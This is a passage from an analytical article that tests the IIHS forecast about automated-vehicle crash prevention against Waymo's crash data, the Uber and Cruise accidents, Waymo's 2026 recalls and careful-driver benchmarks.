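| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, recognising a hazard too late | 23% involved nothing else |
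| Incapacitation | Alcohol, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong or excessive evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |

The last three rows overlap, and they count only the crashes that are left after removing the first two groups.

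Automated cars don't get distracted or drunk, so Mueller and colleagues assumed that they would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, which make up 33% of the total. (Early press reports gave the figure for the first row as 24%.) The other 67% could remain. These include crashes in which the driver looked too late and was also speeding, because an automated car that drives as fast as people do might still be unable to stop.

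According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the estimate assumes that every vehicle on the road drives itself, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. Those assumptions are optimistic, but the estimate also makes the pessimistic assumption that the cars would take the same risks as people. IIHS concluded that preventing the remaining crashes would require designers to put safety ahead of passengers' desire for speed and convenience.

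The 33% is therefore a conditional estimate, and many headlines left out the conditions. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of companies, charities and universities, objected to the conditions. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* reports that the coalition thought the five categories were valuable but saw no reason to assume that developers would build cars that respond badly to what they detect. The coalition compared the conclusion to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. It also argued that no developer had suggested letting a passenger's hurry override safety, and that automated cars would have a huge advantage in carrying out manoeuvres.

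Neither side paid much attention to another limitation. A survey of human crashes omits situations that people handle so easily that nobody crashes, and a machine may fail in some of those.

### What the 94% figure means

Supporters of automated cars often cite the same survey for the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. The survey recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the last event in the chain that led to the crash. In 94% of cases, that reason was driver error.

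Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, gives an example of how much the critical reason for a crash leaves out. A woman was driving downhill around a bend in the rain, near the speed limit, when her car slid on standing water, crossed the road and hit a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread left, so the investigators recorded them as the critical reason. They listed the wet road and driving too fast for the conditions as associated factors. The crash therefore counts among the 6% not attributed to drivers, although a slower driver might have avoided it. Similarly, a crash among the 94% attributed to drivers may have involved worn tyres or a badly designed junction.

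The figure therefore doesn't mean that drivers were the only cause of 94% of crashes, or that they were to blame. Replacing drivers would prevent 94% of crashes only if their replacement never made a dangerous error at the same point in the chain of events.

### The crash record of driverless fleets

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the most data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. At the rates Waymo gives, average drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with an injury over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 180, regardless of who was at fault, which is 82% fewer. The reduction was 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

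The results for injury crashes differ by type:

| Type of crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
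| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

One of Waymo's largest crash reductions is at intersections, where drivers have to judge gaps and guess what others will do. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen much less and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth for average drivers.

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and official mileage for the same cities. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report. An earlier version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covered 56.7 million miles.

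IIHS obtained a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. That was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, and Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than theirs.

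The human crash rate used for comparison depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77, partly because Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts. But Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes, and the two estimates of the percentage difference between Waymo and human drivers are almost the same, which is better evidence than either estimate alone.

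Some of the detailed results are much less certain. The IIHS sample contained only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could be anything from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. The sample included no fatal crashes, but human drivers in those areas were involved in one only about every 45 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would also have had none about a third of the time. About half of the Waymo cars in the sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure.

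Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies, which don't publish enough mileage for this kind of comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early data from San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while its competitor Cruise crashed significantly more often.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes rather than their frequency, so it did not need mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. Most of the driverless cars were Waymo's. Without them, the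 ratio was similar but much less certain.

Jang also found that when vehicles travelling in the same direction scraped each other, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Crash statistics record a stationary car as the one that was hit, even if it stopped where no driver would expect, so counting who hit whom can hide a decision error like the abrupt stop at an empty roundabout.

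### Tempe and San Francisco

The two accidents that most damaged the industry involved cars from outside Waymo's fleet. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.

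The car was travelling at 45 mph and detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 113 metres away. Stopping from that speed with hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 30 metres. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the braking system to handle. Uber had also ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but the operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

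IIHS used this accident as an example of its categories, because the car first struggled to identify Herzberg, then failed to predict that she would cross, and finally failed to carry out the right manoeuvre. That description is accurate, but it treats the lack of emergency braking as an error the car made in the moment, when people had chosen to go without it long before the car reached her.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the state's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

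Appicharla analysed the case by combining the Swiss cheese model with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a structured list of questions about what managers should have controlled, and found eight inadequate defences. Only two concerned the people on the road: the training and monitoring of operators and of road users. The others were Uber's design rules, its engineering and software safety processes, the state's oversight, and rules or policies at the national level. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, which took away a layer of protection. The company had no safety management system before the crash, and its test plan included no independent collision warning or emergency brake.

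These findings lead to better remedies than telling operators not to use their phones. Appicharla's attribution of most of the failings to biases such as availability and anchoring is less convincing, because the analysis relies on published documents that contain little evidence of how anyone at Uber or in government reasoned. Appicharla also criticises the NTSB for not investigating whether gaps in the training data explain why the software misclassified Herzberg. If that criticism is right, the organisational causes are better documented than the failure of the learned model.

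The 2023 San Francisco accident began when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Cruise car then dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise ended its driverless service that October.

The dragging falls outside Mueller and colleagues' five categories, which cover only the events that lead up to a crash. That limit is reasonable for human drivers, because most people who have just hit someone know it and don't need a rule telling them to stay where they are. An automated car needs some way to detect that a person may be underneath it before it decides whether to move.

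### School buses, floods and closed lanes

In the United States, drivers who meet a school bus with flashing red lights generally have to stop and stay stopped while children get on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that could let cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drive on before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

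The cars had detected the buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A waiting car could drive on to clear the path if the software determined that the car was in the bus's way. In Reason's terms, this is a rule-based mistake, because a sensible rule about making way for buses overrode the more important rule about staying stopped.

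Waymo updated the software of more than 3,000 vehicles in November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

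Passing a stopped school bus belongs on a list of driver errors, since five other vehicles also passed this one. But this car passed it for a reason that wouldn't be on that list. Its software stopped the car correctly and requested help, and then a person in another state made the error. A Concurrent Task Analysis, which follows failures between machine and operator, would be more likely to reveal this problem than a study of what drivers do.

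In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's update had fixed the defect, because most of the violations had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. An update fixes such a defect only if the engineers have found every way the error arises.

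Waymo's other recalls in 2026 had different causes:

- In April, an empty car drove into deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the software could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.
- Cars entered closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports from a recall in June. Further incidents followed, and in November California barred Waymo from its freeways. The company then suspended freeway driving across the country.
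- Another recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A driver would normally remember that the officer was still there.

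*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Most of these failures are missing from the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from passing school buses or entering closed freeway lanes, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The crash rate measures harm so far on ordinary streets, so it can be low even when a series of recalls reveals decisions that could cause harm later.

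### A careful driver as the yardstick

The average driver is a lenient standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo looks for a benchmark that reflects a "nominal safe driver" and rejects a comparison with drivers at their worst.

UN Regulation 157 takes a similar approach for cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. In situations such as another car cutting in, they must avoid any collision that a model of a competent and careful driver could have prevented. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes hard. If the car cutting in is 30 km/h slower, the gap shrinks by almost ten metres before the brakes engage. The model driver can't avoid a crash if the gap was only ten metres at first,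 but can easily avoid one if it was 30.

The model uses a theory of human performance to test whether a machine does at least as well as a person in the same situation. The test applies even if the machine doesn't work like a person.

Waymo used a model of this kind after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The girl had run into the road between standing vehicles, and she suffered minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so by these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

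This comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph and covers only how quickly they react. A careful driver might have approached more slowly because children and a crossing guard were nearby at the start of the school day. Braking with the same force over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is about 16, so at 15 mph the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. By the same rough calculation, the attentive driver in the model would have avoided her by approaching at a little under 10 mph.

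NHTSA is investigating how the car should behave near schools, including its speed. In the categories of Mueller and colleagues, the model tests sensing and execution but not planning, and they expected planning errors to be the largest group that remained. A better benchmark would also have to specify how fast a careful driver approaches a school.

### How good was the forecast?

The forecast that automated cars would prevent 33% of crashes was far too low for Waymo. Its 82% reduction is more impressive because the forecast was for a world without human drivers, while Waymo's cars share the road with people who run into them. But the forecast also assumed that automated cars would take risks as people do. That assumption remains untested, because nobody has operated a large driverless fleet that speeds like the average driver. Waymo's results are consistent with IIHS's advice to put safety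 first and, at least for this company, with the industry's reply that developers would do so anyway.

The forecast's main warning, that good perception isn't enough, was largely right. The Uber car detected Herzberg in time to stop, and Waymo's cars recognised school buses and flooded lanes and still made the wrong choice. The categories also describe many of these failures reasonably well:

| Failure | Closest category | What the category leaves out |
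|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Predicting and execution | Uber's decision to rely on one operator instead of emergency braking |
| San Francisco | None | What a car should do after a collision |
| School buses | Planning, as an illegal manoeuvre | A rule about making way for buses, and a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| Flooded road | Planning, as driving too fast for the conditions | Software that had no sufficient rule for stopping |
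| Closed freeway lanes | Planning, as an illegal manoeuvre | A defect shared by the whole fleet |
| Police officer at an intersection | Sensing and perceiving | Losing track of someone who is briefly out of sight |

The forecast was less successful at explaining why cars would make such errors. Mueller and colleagues expected trouble from passengers who wanted to go faster, because speeding and illegal manoeuvres usually reflect a driver's preferences. None of the failures in the table happened because a passenger was in a hurry. Waymo's car passed the school bus in Austin because someone in Michigan gave it a wrong answer, and the car in the flood was empty. A designer who had followed the study closely would have made the cars obey speed limits and resist impatient passengers, but would not have learned from it that two rules about buses conflict.
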